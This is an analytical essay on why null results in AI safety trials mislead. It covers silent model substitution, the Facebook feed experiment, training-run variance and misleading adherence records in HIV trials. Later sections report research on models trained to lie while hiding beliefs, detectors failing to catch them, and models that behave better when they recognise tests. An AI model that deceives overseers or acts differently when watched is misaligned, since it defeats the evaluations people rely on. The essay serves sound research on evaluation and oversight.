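Chauvin and colleagues built a cheap test for silent changes. Before it produces a token, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some providers will return the logarithms of the highest few probabilities. These numbers shift slightly when the model changes, but they also fluctuate when it doesn't, because the hardware varies and the provider processes each request alongside other people's. The test has to separate a real shift from this noise, and it works as follows:

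1. Send the one-letter prompt "x" N times. Each time, request a single token and record the log probabilities of the most likely candidates.
2. Do the same at a later date.
3. For each candidate token, average the log probability over the N replies in each batch. If a token is missing from a reply's list, use the lowest value on that list, because the true value can't be higher.
4. For each token, take the absolute difference between the two batch averages. The mean of these differences over all tokens is the test statistic, S.
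5. Pool the 2N replies, split them at random into two batches of N, and compute S again. Repeat this many times.
6. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an S at least as large as the real one.

The shuffling works because, if nothing has changed, the dates on the replies are arbitrary labels. In an invented example with two tokens, the averages move from −0.50 and −1.20 to −0.70 and −1.10. The absolute differences are 0.20 and 0.10, and S is their mean, 0.15. If only 8 of 1,000 random splits produce an S of 0.15 or more, the p-value is 0.008, and noise is an unlikely explanation.

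To measure how well this works, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered copies of five open models, some only slightly different from the original. Given one altered and one unaltered model, the test statistic was higher for the altered one about 92% of the time. The figure was 88% when the test compared the models' scores on algebra questions and 67% when it compared longer samples of their text. Hourly monitoring for a year would cost about 14 cents with log probabilities and $332 with the algebra questions.

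They then monitored 189 endpoints (addresses through which programs can use a particular model) at 10 providers, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, at 29 endpoints and seven providers. They compared each 24-query window with the one before it and, instead of using the p-value, reported a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

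The 37 changes come to 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes arrive at random at that rate, an eight-week trial has about a 12% chance of at least one, and a three-month trial about 19%. The rate varied widely between providers. The 14 endpoints at Fireworks had 2.2 suspected changes per endpoint per year, and at that rate a three-month trial would have a 42% chance of at least one. The 19 endpoints at OpenAI had none, compared with about six expected at the average rate.

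Nobody has confirmed these suspected changes. Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier cases. Two did not answer and two declined to give details, although one of those two, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and one of the 37 was probably a superficial change in how the provider splits text into tokens. The threshold of 12 standard deviations will also miss small changes. The bigger limitation for trials is that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a widely used gateway, returned log probabilities.

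### Testing whether it is the right model

Comparing a model's outputs with its earlier ones can reveal a change during a trial, but not whether the provider served the wrong model from the start. To check that, an auditor needs a trusted copy of the right model for comparison. Cai and colleagues state the null hypothesis as P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x), meaning that for every prompt x, the service produces each reply y with the same probability as the specified model.

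If the service returns only text, the auditor can compare a collection of its replies with a collection from the trusted copy. The auditor usually measures how similar the replies are within each collection and between the two, then shuffles them as in the test above. Cai and colleagues tried this on large Llama models, with a quantised version supplying some of the replies. When one reply in five came from the quantised version, the test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, which is also its false-alarm rate. For smaller models, the detection rate stayed below 20% even when every reply came from the quantised version.

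So an identity check can also produce an uninformative null result. But a check used to defend a null result doesn't always have to detect small amounts of substitution. In the filter trial, the null result rules out a halving of harm as long as π is above 0.24. If the treatment were a safer model and the results were the same, the check would only need to rule out that about three quarters or more of the assigned accounts got the ordinary model instead. That much substitution is far easier to detect than one reply in five from the wrong model, although a near-identical substitute could still go undetected.

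A provider can also evade the check by recognising common test prompts and sending only those to the genuine model, or by no longer returning log probabilities. Asking the chatbot what it is doesn't help much. In Cai and colleagues' tests, models could usually name their family, but they gave reliable answers about their size or quantisation less than 5% of the time, and a system prompt could make them give another company's name.

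Researchers could also send the same harmless prompts through accounts in both groups and test whether the replies come from the same distribution. This doesn't require a trusted copy of the system, and it checks for changes that affect one group more than the other, which would bias the trial. It works only if the safety measure doesn't change replies to those prompts and the provider treats the test accounts like any others.

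### When an honest change looks like substitution

A provider can serve the promised model and still fail an identity test, because a model's replies also depend on its settings. Lu and colleagues showed this for coding agents, which are AI programs that read, edit and run code. They set up an honest service that always used the open model Qwen3.5-27B, and tested it in nine legitimate configurations. These differed in whether step-by-step reasoning was on, in the system prompt or in the numerical precision. Each of six existing tests wrongly flagged the service in at least one configuration, and three always flagged it when reasoning was off.

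With Lu and colleagues' own measurements of the agent's behaviour, making the audit four times as large raised the average rate of false alarms from 23.7% to 37.0%. The tests compare the service with the model in one reference configuration. With reasoning off, the replies come from a different distribution, so the null hypothesis is false and a bigger sample is more likely to reject it. The mistake is to conclude from the different distribution that the model is different.

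Allowing some tolerance for differences doesn't solve the problem, because three of the honest configurations changed the agent's behaviour more than three alterations of the model did. One of those alterations removed the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, which matters more in a safety trial than any of the honest changes. When Lu and colleagues set the tolerance just high enough for every honest configuration to pass, the test detected none of the three alterations.

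Their solution is to have the provider list its permitted configurations in advance. The auditor collects reference data for each one and rejects the provider's claim only if no single configuration explains all the evidence. For the Qwen model, this reduced false alarms from 68.6% to 1.4%. The method assumes that an honest provider stays in one configuration throughout the audit. The evidence for the method so far comes from its inventors.

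A researcher running a trial can't ignore honest changes of configuration, though a customer checking that they got the model they paid for can. If reasoning is off for the treatment group and on for the comparison group, the trial is biased even though everyone has the promised model. Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any systematic change that affects replies, whatever its cause. The trial's list of permitted configurations should therefore contain only those that the trial plan allows, and both groups should have the same ones.

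### What hardware attestation would add

All these tests use a model's replies to infer which model is running, whereas hardware attestation provides direct evidence. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator can't secretly alter. The hardware computes a short fingerprint of the software and model weights in this environment and signs it with a key from the manufacturer. An auditor checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved version.

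This avoids the weaknesses of statistical tests. A quantised model has a different fingerprint even when its replies are almost the same, and recognising an auditor's prompts no longer helps a dishonest provider if every request comes with proof of where it ran. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown for a small Llama model on a single GPU. With 64 simultaneous requests, total output fell by about 3% and the wait for the first token grew by 16%. With one request at a time, output fell by 15%.

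The main obstacle to attestation is getting the provider to agree. The provider needs suitable hardware, and outsiders need to be able to inspect the software that runs the model and obtain the approved fingerprints. Researchers also have to trust the hardware manufacturer instead of the provider. Attestation covers only what runs inside the protected environment. In the filter trial, proof that the right chatbot ran would not show that the filter ran, unless the company also put the filter and the rule that switches it on inside that environment.

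Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, propose a check for services that show users a short summary of the model's reasoning beside the answer. It needs the provider's help at the start but no access to its servers afterwards. Before deployment, a trusted auditor trains a small add-on for each model that makes its summaries use certain words slightly more often, and keeps the list of words secret. Later, the auditor counts those words in a summary to check which model probably wrote it. The check certifies only the summary. If a provider generates answers separately, they can come from another model, and Zhang and colleagues say that ruling this out requires attestation or some other link between the summary and the answer.

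### The 2020 Facebook feed experiment

The comparison group's system can also change, and the best-documented case is an experiment on feed ranking. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, studied Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election, in cooperation with Meta, which owns both. From 24 September to 23 December, they randomly assigned some consenting users to a feed that showed the newest posts first, while the comparison group kept the usual feed, ordered by an algorithm.

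Guess and colleagues found that users given the newest-first feed spent substantially less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content on both. On Facebook, these users also saw less content that was uncivil or contained slurs. But the researchers detected no effect on political attitudes or polarisation. Many readers took this null result as evidence that feed algorithms are not a major cause of polarisation.

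But Facebook's usual feed didn't stay the same, because Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its algorithm around the election to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that these changes overlapped with the experiment in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a letter to *Science*, which had published the experiment. Changes to the ranking would have affected the comparison group far more than the group whose feed ignored the ranking, so the comparison group may in effect have received safety measures of its own.

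Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset from Meta to estimate how much this mattered. The share of news article views on Facebook that went to untrustworthy outlets fell by around 24% in the period from election day, 3 November, to March. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the newest-first feed.

As a rough calculation, let the share of untrustworthy content in the newest-first feed be 100, which makes the share in the algorithmic feed 59.1. If the emergency changes cut the algorithmic share by 24% for the whole experiment, it would have been about 78 without them (59.1/0.76). The gap between the feeds would then have been 22%, roughly half the gap the experiment found. If the changes took effect only on election day, they covered 51 of the 91 days, and the gap without them would have been about 32%.

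Neither figure is a reliable correction. The 24% comes from comparing Facebook before and during the emergency period, so other events around the election could have contributed. Bagchi and colleagues mention a possible surge in election misinformation and note that the two periods don't match exactly. The two teams also measured different things. Guess and colleagues classified posts as untrustworthy if they came from users with two or more reports against them, while Bagchi and colleagues used an outside organisation's ratings of news outlets.

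Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that the results might have been different with another ranking system as the comparison. That is a fair caveat about applying the findings elsewhere, but it doesn't tell readers that the ranking system changed during the experiment. The dispute has since spread to the wider collaboration with Meta. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, addressed to two members of the original team, objects that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. Thorp and Vinson (2024) discussed the criticism in a *Science* editorial, *Context matters in social media*. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, they wanted the caveat to be more prominent than a letter would make it. Figures from the original paper also need to be checked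 against Guess's December 2024 correction in the same journal.

### Which Facebook findings survive

The experiment is still sound as a description of what happened in late 2020. It assigned feeds at random, and its results show how the newest-first feed compared with the feed Facebook was actually serving at the time. The criticism applies when someone uses those results to describe Facebook's algorithm in ordinary times.

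The newest-first feed probably did increase the share of untrustworthy content people saw, though the size of the increase is uncertain. The emergency changes could explain the whole difference only if they had cut the untrustworthy share by 41% throughout the experiment, and Bagchi and colleagues measured a cut of 24%. People also saw more untrustworthy content with the newest-first feed on Instagram, and their figure covers only Facebook.

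The finding about time spent looks even safer, because demoting untrustworthy news is unlikely to have made people spend much longer on the usual feed. The emergency changes may instead have made that feed less engaging, since some Facebook employees have claimed that the company withdrew them for the sake of growth. If so, the experiment understated the difference in time.

The null result on attitudes is the hardest to interpret. Suppose the ordinary algorithm makes people 0.05 standard deviations more polarised than a newest-first feed does, and the emergency changes cut this difference to 0.01. The experiment would then have had only the remaining 0.01 to detect. It is equally possible that neither the algorithm nor the emergency changes had any effect on attitudes. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because no group had the ordinary algorithm throughout.

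The emergency changes probably made the two groups' feeds differ more in untrustworthy content. This gives some support to the null result, because if seeing such content for a few weeks had a strong effect on attitudes, the experiment should have had a better chance of finding it. But the ordinary algorithm could also affect attitudes in other ways, for instance by promoting posts that make people angry, and the emergency changes may have weakened those effects.

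Results from before the election might avoid the problem, but they would reflect shorter exposure and less data. Using them also depends on knowing when Meta made each change, and for most of the 63, neither the timing nor the exact effect is public. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, argues that the public should know more about them. Guess and colleagues had registered their plans in advance, which limits what researchers can change after they see the data, but platforms don't register changes to their algorithms. Bagchi and colleagues point out that a company that knew it was under study could adjust its algorithm to look better, although they present no evidence that Meta made its changes for that reason. Researchers can depend less on the platform by changing the feed themselves, as Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did on X in *Reranking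 partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

### Comparison participants who find AI elsewhere

In the Facebook experiment, the platform changed what the comparison group got. Participants can also change it themselves. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected cheating to be a bigger problem in trials of AI than in trials of drugs, especially when the comparison group has internet access. Anyone with a browser can open a chatbot, but people in the comparison group of a drug trial usually can't get the drug.

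Practitioners distinguish this direct contamination from spillover, in which participants benefit from the AI through other people without using it themselves. For example, a programmer without AI access may copy a technique from a colleague who has access. Blocking websites prevents direct contamination but not spillover, which is most likely in classrooms, laboratories and workplaces where people share what they learn.

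Some practitioners lend participants restricted laptops or block AI sites on the network, as Active Site did in its biology trial. Others offer an amnesty after the study, so participants can admit to using AI without losing their payment or facing another penalty. This probably makes the answers more honest, though they are still self-reports. Several practitioners preferred to give participants a reason to follow the rules rather than rely on catching those who break them.

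Some remedies create new problems. Removing participants who broke the rules from the analysis undoes part of the randomisation. Having the groups work at different times keeps them from talking to each other, but a silent update can then change the AI system between one group's turn and the other's. If the comparison group of a chatbot safety trial takes part in March and the group assigned the safety measure takes part in May, the trial can't separate the effect of an April update from that of the safety measure.

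It can also be unclear what counts as contamination. Programmers had automatic code completion long before AI assistants, and ordinary software increasingly includes AI. Researchers running a trial of AI access have to decide whether the comparison group may use these tools. If they allow it, the trial estimates what the new system adds to the existing tools. Otherwise, it compares the new system with a way of working that is becoming less common.

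The same choice arises with safety measures. Suppose a company tests a warning about flattery on users who have already seen similar warnings in other chatbots. A null result may mean that one more warning adds nothing, which is what the company needs to know to decide whether to introduce its own. But a regulator deciding whether all chatbots may drop their warnings needs a comparison group that has seen none, which this trial lacks.

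## Trials in which the treated unit is a model

When the safety measure is a new way of training a model, the units in the trial are training runs, each of which produces one copy of the model. Suppose a company wants its coding model to stop hiding its mistakes. It trains six copies from the same starting point and randomly picks three to get extra examples of an assistant admitting mistakes. The other three get the same number of ordinary examples instead. The outcome is the percentage of test tasks in which a copy hides a mistake.

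Delivery here means that the extra examples were used in training. Receipt means that the model acquired what they were meant to teach, a general willingness to admit mistakes. A failure at either stage, or later, can produce a null result. Delivery fails if a bug makes the training program skip the file of examples. Receipt fails if the model is trained on every example but learns only to apologise in a stock phrase. Even if both succeed, the model may admit the mistakes it notices but fail to notice most of them.

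Training logs can show whether the file was skipped. Showing whether the model learned the right thing requires a manipulation check, a separate measurement of whether the treatment changed its immediate target. Outsiders often can't check the logs. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) noted that several leading developers had publicly mentioned removing harmful text from their training data, but that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they judged whether it worked.

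The comparison group needs ordinary examples because any further training can change a model's safety. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models (trained them further on a smaller dataset) on harmless questions and answers, and both became more willing to fulfil harmful requests. The increase was much smaller when one of the models trained on its own answers to the same questions. If the comparison copies got no extra training, the exclusion restriction would fail, because assignment would determine both whether a copy was trained further and whether it saw the examples about admitting mistakes.

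### Why more prompts don't replace more runs

If the company tests each copy on 10,000 prompts, it has 30,000 graded answers per group. These answers can't be analysed like the accounts in the filter trial, because the 10,000 answers from one copy all depend on the same training run. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the data. Researchers control this chance with a number called the seed, and a different seed gives a somewhat different model. If one run produces an unusually candid copy, that will affect all 10,000 of its answers.

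With k runs per group and m prompts per run, the standard error of the difference between the groups is

√[(2/k) × (σ_b² + σ_w²/m)]

where σ_b is the standard deviation between runs and σ_w is the standard deviation of single answers within a run. Extra prompts shrink only the second term. Suppose σ_b is 2 percentage points and the copies hide mistakes in about 10% of tasks, which makes σ_w 30 points. With three runs per group and unlimited prompts, the standard error is 2 × √(2/3), or 1.63 points. The 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors to each side instead of the usual 1.96, because the company has to estimate the spread between runs from only six of them. That gives ±4.5 points.

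| Runs per group | 100 prompts per run | 1,000 | 10,000 | Unlimited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | ±8.2 | ±5.0 | ±4.6 | ±4.5 |
| 5 | ±5.3 | ±3.2 | ±2.9 | ±2.9 |
| 10 | ±3.4 | ±2.1 | ±1.9 | ±1.9 |

An analyst who treated the 30,000 answers per group as independent would report an interval of ±0.5 points. That interval would contain the true effect only about 23% of the time. A company could then announce that its null result rules out any reduction in the rate of hidden mistakes larger than half a point, even though its data are compatible with a reduction of 4 points, or 40% of all hidden mistakes.

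*Projected Distillation* (2026) distinguishes claims about a checkpoint, meaning one saved copy of a model, from claims about a training method. Single answers are the right units for claims about a checkpoint. Repeated tests of one checkpoint show how well its score would reproduce, but not how another training run would score. That is enough for a customer choosing between two finished models, but a regulator deciding whether to require the training method needs to know how other runs would score.

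### How much identical training runs differ

The assumed 2 points may be optimistic for fine-tuning. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a reasoning test, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They had already spent weeks interpreting differences between training recipes that were all smaller than the gap between the best and worst of these runs. They calculated that they would need about 11 runs per group for a 90% chance of detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points.

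Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. If scores are normally distributed across runs, a standard deviation of 4.4 from three runs is compatible with a true value anywhere from 2.3 to 28. But *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports similar variation in other fine-tuning experiments. Its least stable task had a standard deviation of about 4.3 points across five seeds (a variance of 18.22).

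Safety scores also vary between seeds. Fraser and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset five times and tested every copy on 440 harmful requests. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Some of that gap comes from randomness in how the model generates its answers. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful than the originals in every case, so an effect can be large enough to detect despite this much noise.

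A researcher who trains a model only once may report an effect or a null depending on the random seed. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task such as writing insecure code starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. They trained 12 open models with two seeds each and collected 720 responses per trained model. Two of the 12 models showed a significant effect with both seeds, and three others showed one with only a single seed. For Llama-3.1-70B, the effect on a ten-point scale was 0.99 with the first seed, which was not significant, and 2.06 with the second, which was. These two estimates may differ only by chance, but a paper based on the first seed alone would still have reported a null.

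*The FID Lottery* (2026) measured both kinds of variation on a larger scale, though in the image-quality scores of an image generator. Across 25 training runs, the standard deviation between runs was 3.2 times the standard deviation between repeated samples from the same run.

Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, looks more stable. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared fifty pretraining runs of small models and found that they mostly developed in highly consistent ways, with a few outliers. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports a standard deviation of only 0.1 points across three runs, but this is for an average over ten benchmarks, and the runs differed only in the last tenth of training. An average can also hide variation in individual tests. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*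 (2026), the average score varied by 0.5 points across three seeds, while the method's estimated effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. A safety trial usually measures one specific behaviour, so a stable broad average is weak evidence that the trial's own measure would be stable.

### Filtering training data, with a check on what the model learned

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and removed text about potentially dangerous biology from the training data of some. They replaced the removed documents so that every model trained on the same amount of text. Their stricter filter took out 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. This figure shows that the filter ran, but not how much of the relevant text it caught or what the model still learned about the subject.

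O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice biology questions, as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, against 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the options together. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, while their general knowledge was intact. Yet they could still use this kind of biology information when it was in the text they were given. A trial that measured only this ability would have found little effect, even though the filter had worked as intended.

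The same paper also reports a null result that is much harder to interpret. O'Brien and colleagues expected false information about the dangerous topics to protect the models further, so they added documents full of errors to the last phase of training. They found no compelling evidence of benefit beyond filtering, and training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect that the documents failed to give the models coherent false beliefs, which would be a failure of receipt. They also suggest that the documents' biological vocabulary helped the models exploit shortcuts in the test, which would be a fault in the outcome measure. Asking the models whether they believed the false claims would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

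Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, built a check into their questions. They suspected that models learn to misbehave partly from reading about AI systems that misbehave, so they trained four models that differed only in the text about AI in their data. Each test question offered one acceptable action and one misaligned action, such as deceiving the developers or seeking power. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers had generated training documents about similar scenarios. They withheld the other 1,503 from this process, to see whether the models had learned something more general. The models chose the misaligned action this often:

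| Training data | Questions with related documents | Withheld questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI changed the answers to both sets of questions, which suggests that the model acquired a general tendency. The documents about misaligned AI had no effect on the answers to the withheld questions.

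Neither study was a randomised trial. The researchers decided which data each model would get, and Tice and colleagues used an unfiltered model that O'Brien and colleagues had already trained. The lack of randomisation matters less here than it would with people, because self-selection and dropout don't arise with training runs. The bigger problem is that Tice and colleagues trained only one model per condition, each taking about 20,000 hours of processor time. Their error bars show variation between prompt wordings, not between training runs.

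With one run per condition, a difference D is statistically significant only if the standard deviation between runs is below D/(1.96 × √2). For the fall from 45% to 9%, that limit is 13 points, far above the spread in the fine-tuning studies. For the fall to 31% it is 5 points, which is close to that spread, and for the rise to 51% it is 2.2 points. Chance variation between runs is therefore very unlikely to explain the benefit of the well-behaved examples, but it could explain the harm from the misaligned ones. The null result on the withheld questions is also weak evidence, because with a standard deviation of 4.4 points between runs, it is compatible with a rise of up to 12 points.

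Tice and colleagues also report that their method did not protect models against emergent misalignment. The model's choices had already changed broadly on the withheld questions, so a failure to learn from the documents probably does not explain this null result.

The Greek experiment, which was not about safety, had an even clearer manipulation check. The original model never reasoned in Greek in 1,000 cases, whereas the released versions reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time. Accuracy alone would have suggested that the training had done nothing, because the best of 15 fine-tuned versions scored 76.5, against 77.2 for the original. All three runs that differed only in their seed learned to reason in Greek, including the one whose accuracy collapsed. A manipulation check can therefore be reliable with far fewer runs than are needed to measure the outcome.

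### Whether a model trained to lie is lying

Researchers who study deception often train a model to lie and then test whether a lie detector catches it. If the detector finds nothing, it may be a bad detector, or there may have been no lie to find, because the model came to believe the false statement or learned to repeat it without any belief either way. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, looked at seven families of such models and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. This makes both the earlier successes and the earlier failures of lie detectors hard to interpret.

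Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models whose hidden beliefs they could check. One believed that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. When told to translate an English sentence about going to the bakery into French, it used feminine forms, and in its written reasoning it attributed this to the user's gender. On these models, three detectors that use internal activity or output probabilities had a median accuracy of 0.50 to 0.65, where 0.50 is chance. They had reached 0.81 to 0.85 on models merely told to lie.

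This failure is far more informative than the earlier ones because the models were shown to hold beliefs they were hiding. But it covers only some kinds of lie. Showing that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, as Cooney and colleagues point out, so a test cannot include lies that leave no trace. They used the models' written reasoning to verify the beliefs, which gave an advantage to a fourth detector that reads that reasoning and scored 0.82.

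### Models that recognise tests

A method that changes a model's behaviour in ordinary use can still look useless in a trial if the model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose the coding model never hides a mistake when it recognises a test. If it otherwise hides mistakes at rate b, and it recognises a share r of the test tasks as tests, the measured rate will be (1 − r) × b.

Suppose the new training cuts b from 10% to 5%. If all copies recognise 90% of the test tasks, the measured rates are 1% and 0.5%. The difference shrinks from 5 percentage points to 0.5, as it would in the filter trial if the filter reached only a tenth of the accounts. Unequal recognition can remove the measured difference altogether. If the untreated copies recognise 80% of the tasks and the treated copies 60%, both groups hide mistakes in 2% of tasks. The bias can also favour the treatment, since training that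 only makes a model better at spotting tests will lower the measured rate without changing b.

Researchers disagree about how strongly a model's behaviour depends on recognising that it is being tested. The best-known evidence comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research of training meant to stop models from pursuing hidden aims. According to the summary in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026), adding or removing thoughts about being tested in a model's written reasoning changed how often it took covert actions. A fall in covert actions after such training could therefore come partly from better recognition of tests. Donnelly and colleagues also cite Knecht and colleagues (2026), who made similar changes to the reasoning of open models and found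 at most small effects on the models' answers.

Comparing recognition in the treated and untreated groups is difficult because the available measures disagree. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, the share of cases in which the model mentioned, unprompted, that it was being tested fell from 11.0% for the older version to 2.3% for the newer one. The share in which it identified the test when asked afterwards rose from 12.5% to 45.5%. A researcher who searched only the written reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

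Asking a model whether it is being tested may prompt a suspicion that it didn't have while it was working. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asks models whether transcripts come from tests or ordinary use. This measures whether a model can tell the two apart, not whether it did so during the test.

A model's internal activity is a third possible source of evidence. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that a simple statistical classifier could use this activity to tell test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance in each of six open models. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no suggestion that the prompt might be a test, and the classifier's score barely predicted which answers contained one. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned, because its outputs so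 often described the situation as a test.

To test methods of detecting this recognition from a model's internal activity, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to print a particular symbol in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. None of the methods could reliably predict the symbol. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to a standard multiple-choice exam, but in only 5% of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The HarmBench figure rose to 94.3% when the model was told in its instructions that the conversation was a test. Before this training, the model had mentioned being tested in 14% of its HarmBench answers, so the trained model probably recognised some tests without printing the symbol. The 5% figure alone therefore does not show that recognition does little to hide the effect of a safety measure on such requests.

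## Measuring delivery, and errors in the measurement

The filter trial's null result rules out a halving of harmful exposure only if the delivery contrast, π, is above 0.24. Interpreting the result therefore requires an estimate of π, and the records used to estimate it can be badly wrong. In two large HIV prevention trials, participants' reports and counts of leftover pills suggested that nearly everyone was taking the drug, but blood tests found it in little more than a third of samples at best.

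### Kinds of record

| Record | What it observes | Who controls it | Usual error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-report | What people remember and are willing to admit | The participant | Overstates use |
| Returned or unused product | What came back | The participant | Overstates use, because a missing pill counts as taken |
| Provider log | Events inside the provider's software | The provider | Overstates delivery if it records a setting instead of an action |
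| Independent log | What happened on devices or accounts that researchers monitor | The researcher or an auditor | Misses anything that happens elsewhere |
| Physical or behavioural trace | A consequence of the treatment, such as a drug in the blood or a rewritten reply | Whoever collects and tests the samples | Misses use whose traces have faded, and overstates use if people prepare for the test |

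Drug trials often count returned pills to estimate how many patients took, and an AI trial can use a similar measure. If each user may run 100 safety checks a month on a chatbot's replies, researchers can count how many are left. But a missing check doesn't prove that the user ran it, just as a missing pill doesn't prove that the patient swallowed it. A browser tab left open, for example, might have used up the check.

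Traces of a treatment are harder to fake, but they cover only a limited period. *Accuracy of Self-Report and Pill-Count Measures of Adherence* notes that drug levels in blood plasma may reflect only the last few days, and describes "white-coat adherence", in which participants take the drug only shortly before a clinic visit. In a software trial, the replies can carry the trace, as they do in tests of model identity. A provider that recognises the tests can create the same bias by delivering the treatment only during them.

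A record can also be accurate and still describe the wrong event. Suppose a company's servers send a warning to all 10,000 assigned users. It appears on 9,000 screens, stays in view long enough to read on 5,000, and 3,000 users can later answer a question about what it said. If no comparison user sees a warning, π is 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 or 0.3, depending on which of these events counts as the treatment. A log of displays supports only the 0.9. For a company deciding whether to add the warning, the effect of sending it may be all that matters, but a claim about the effect of reading it should use a value of π close to 0.3. Researchers should ask the question about the warning only after measuring the outcome, because asking it draws attention to the warning.

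### Two HIV prevention trials with high reported adherence

The best-documented case of misleading records is a medical trial of pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), which means giving antiretroviral drugs to people without HIV to prevent infection. *Preexposure Prophylaxis for HIV Infection among African Women* (Van Damme, Corneli and colleagues, 2012) reports the trial, FEM-PrEP, which randomly assigned 2,120 women in Kenya, South Africa and Tanzania to a daily pill of tenofovir and emtricitabine (Truvada) or a daily placebo. The women who became infected included 33 assigned the drug and 35 assigned the placebo. The hazard ratio, which is the infection rate in the drug group divided by the rate in the placebo group, was 0.94 (95% interval 0.59 to 1.52).

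When the women stopped taking the pills, 95% said they had usually or always taken them. Counts of returned pills were consistent with use on 88% of the days when the women had pills available. The researchers also tested stored blood samples, treating at least 10 nanograms of tenofovir per millilitre as evidence of a dose within the previous 48 hours. They matched each woman who became infected with uninfected women in the drug group, and tested samples from the start and end of the period in which the infection occurred. Among the uninfected women, 35% had at least that much of the drug at the start of the period, 37% at the end and 24% both times. Among the infected women, the shares were 26%, 21% and 15%.

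The VOICE trial had the same problem on a larger scale. *Tenofovir-Based Preexposure Prophylaxis for HIV Infection among African Women* (Marrazzo, Ramjee and colleagues, 2015) describes the trial, which assigned 5,029 women in South Africa, Uganda and Zimbabwe to Truvada, tenofovir alone, a tenofovir gel, or a placebo pill or gel. None of the three treatments significantly reduced infections. Measured adherence was 86% by counts of returned products, 90% in face-to-face interviews and 88% when women answered questions privately on a computer, so privacy barely changed the answers. Yet only 25% to 30% of blood samples contained tenofovir, though the test could detect amounts well below the FEM-PrEP threshold. At least half of the women tested in each treatment group had no detectable drug at any quarterly visit.

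In the Partners PrEP trial, by contrast, people given the same pills mostly took them. The trial enrolled 4,758 couples in Kenya and Uganda in which only one partner had HIV (Baeten, Donnell and colleagues, 2012, *Antiretroviral Prophylaxis for HIV Prevention in Heterosexual Men and Women*). Truvada cut infections among the uninfected partners by 75%, and tenofovir alone by 67%. The table gives this trial's blood results as cited by Van Damme and colleagues.

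| Trial and treatment | Use by product count | Drug in blood | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEM-PrEP, Truvada | 88% | 35–37% | 0.94 (0.59–1.52) |
| VOICE, Truvada | 88% | 29% | 1.04 (0.73–1.49) |
| VOICE, tenofovir | 84% | 30% | 1.49 (0.97–2.29) |
| VOICE, gel | 83% | 25% | 0.85 (0.61–1.21) |
| Partners PrEP, Truvada | 97% | 81% | 0.25 (0.13–0.45) |
| Partners PrEP, tenofovir | 97% | 83% | 0.33 (0.19–0.56) |

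Product counts differ by at most 14 points between the trials, so the counts alone would have given little reason to suspect that adherence differed so much.

### What readers concluded before and after the blood tests

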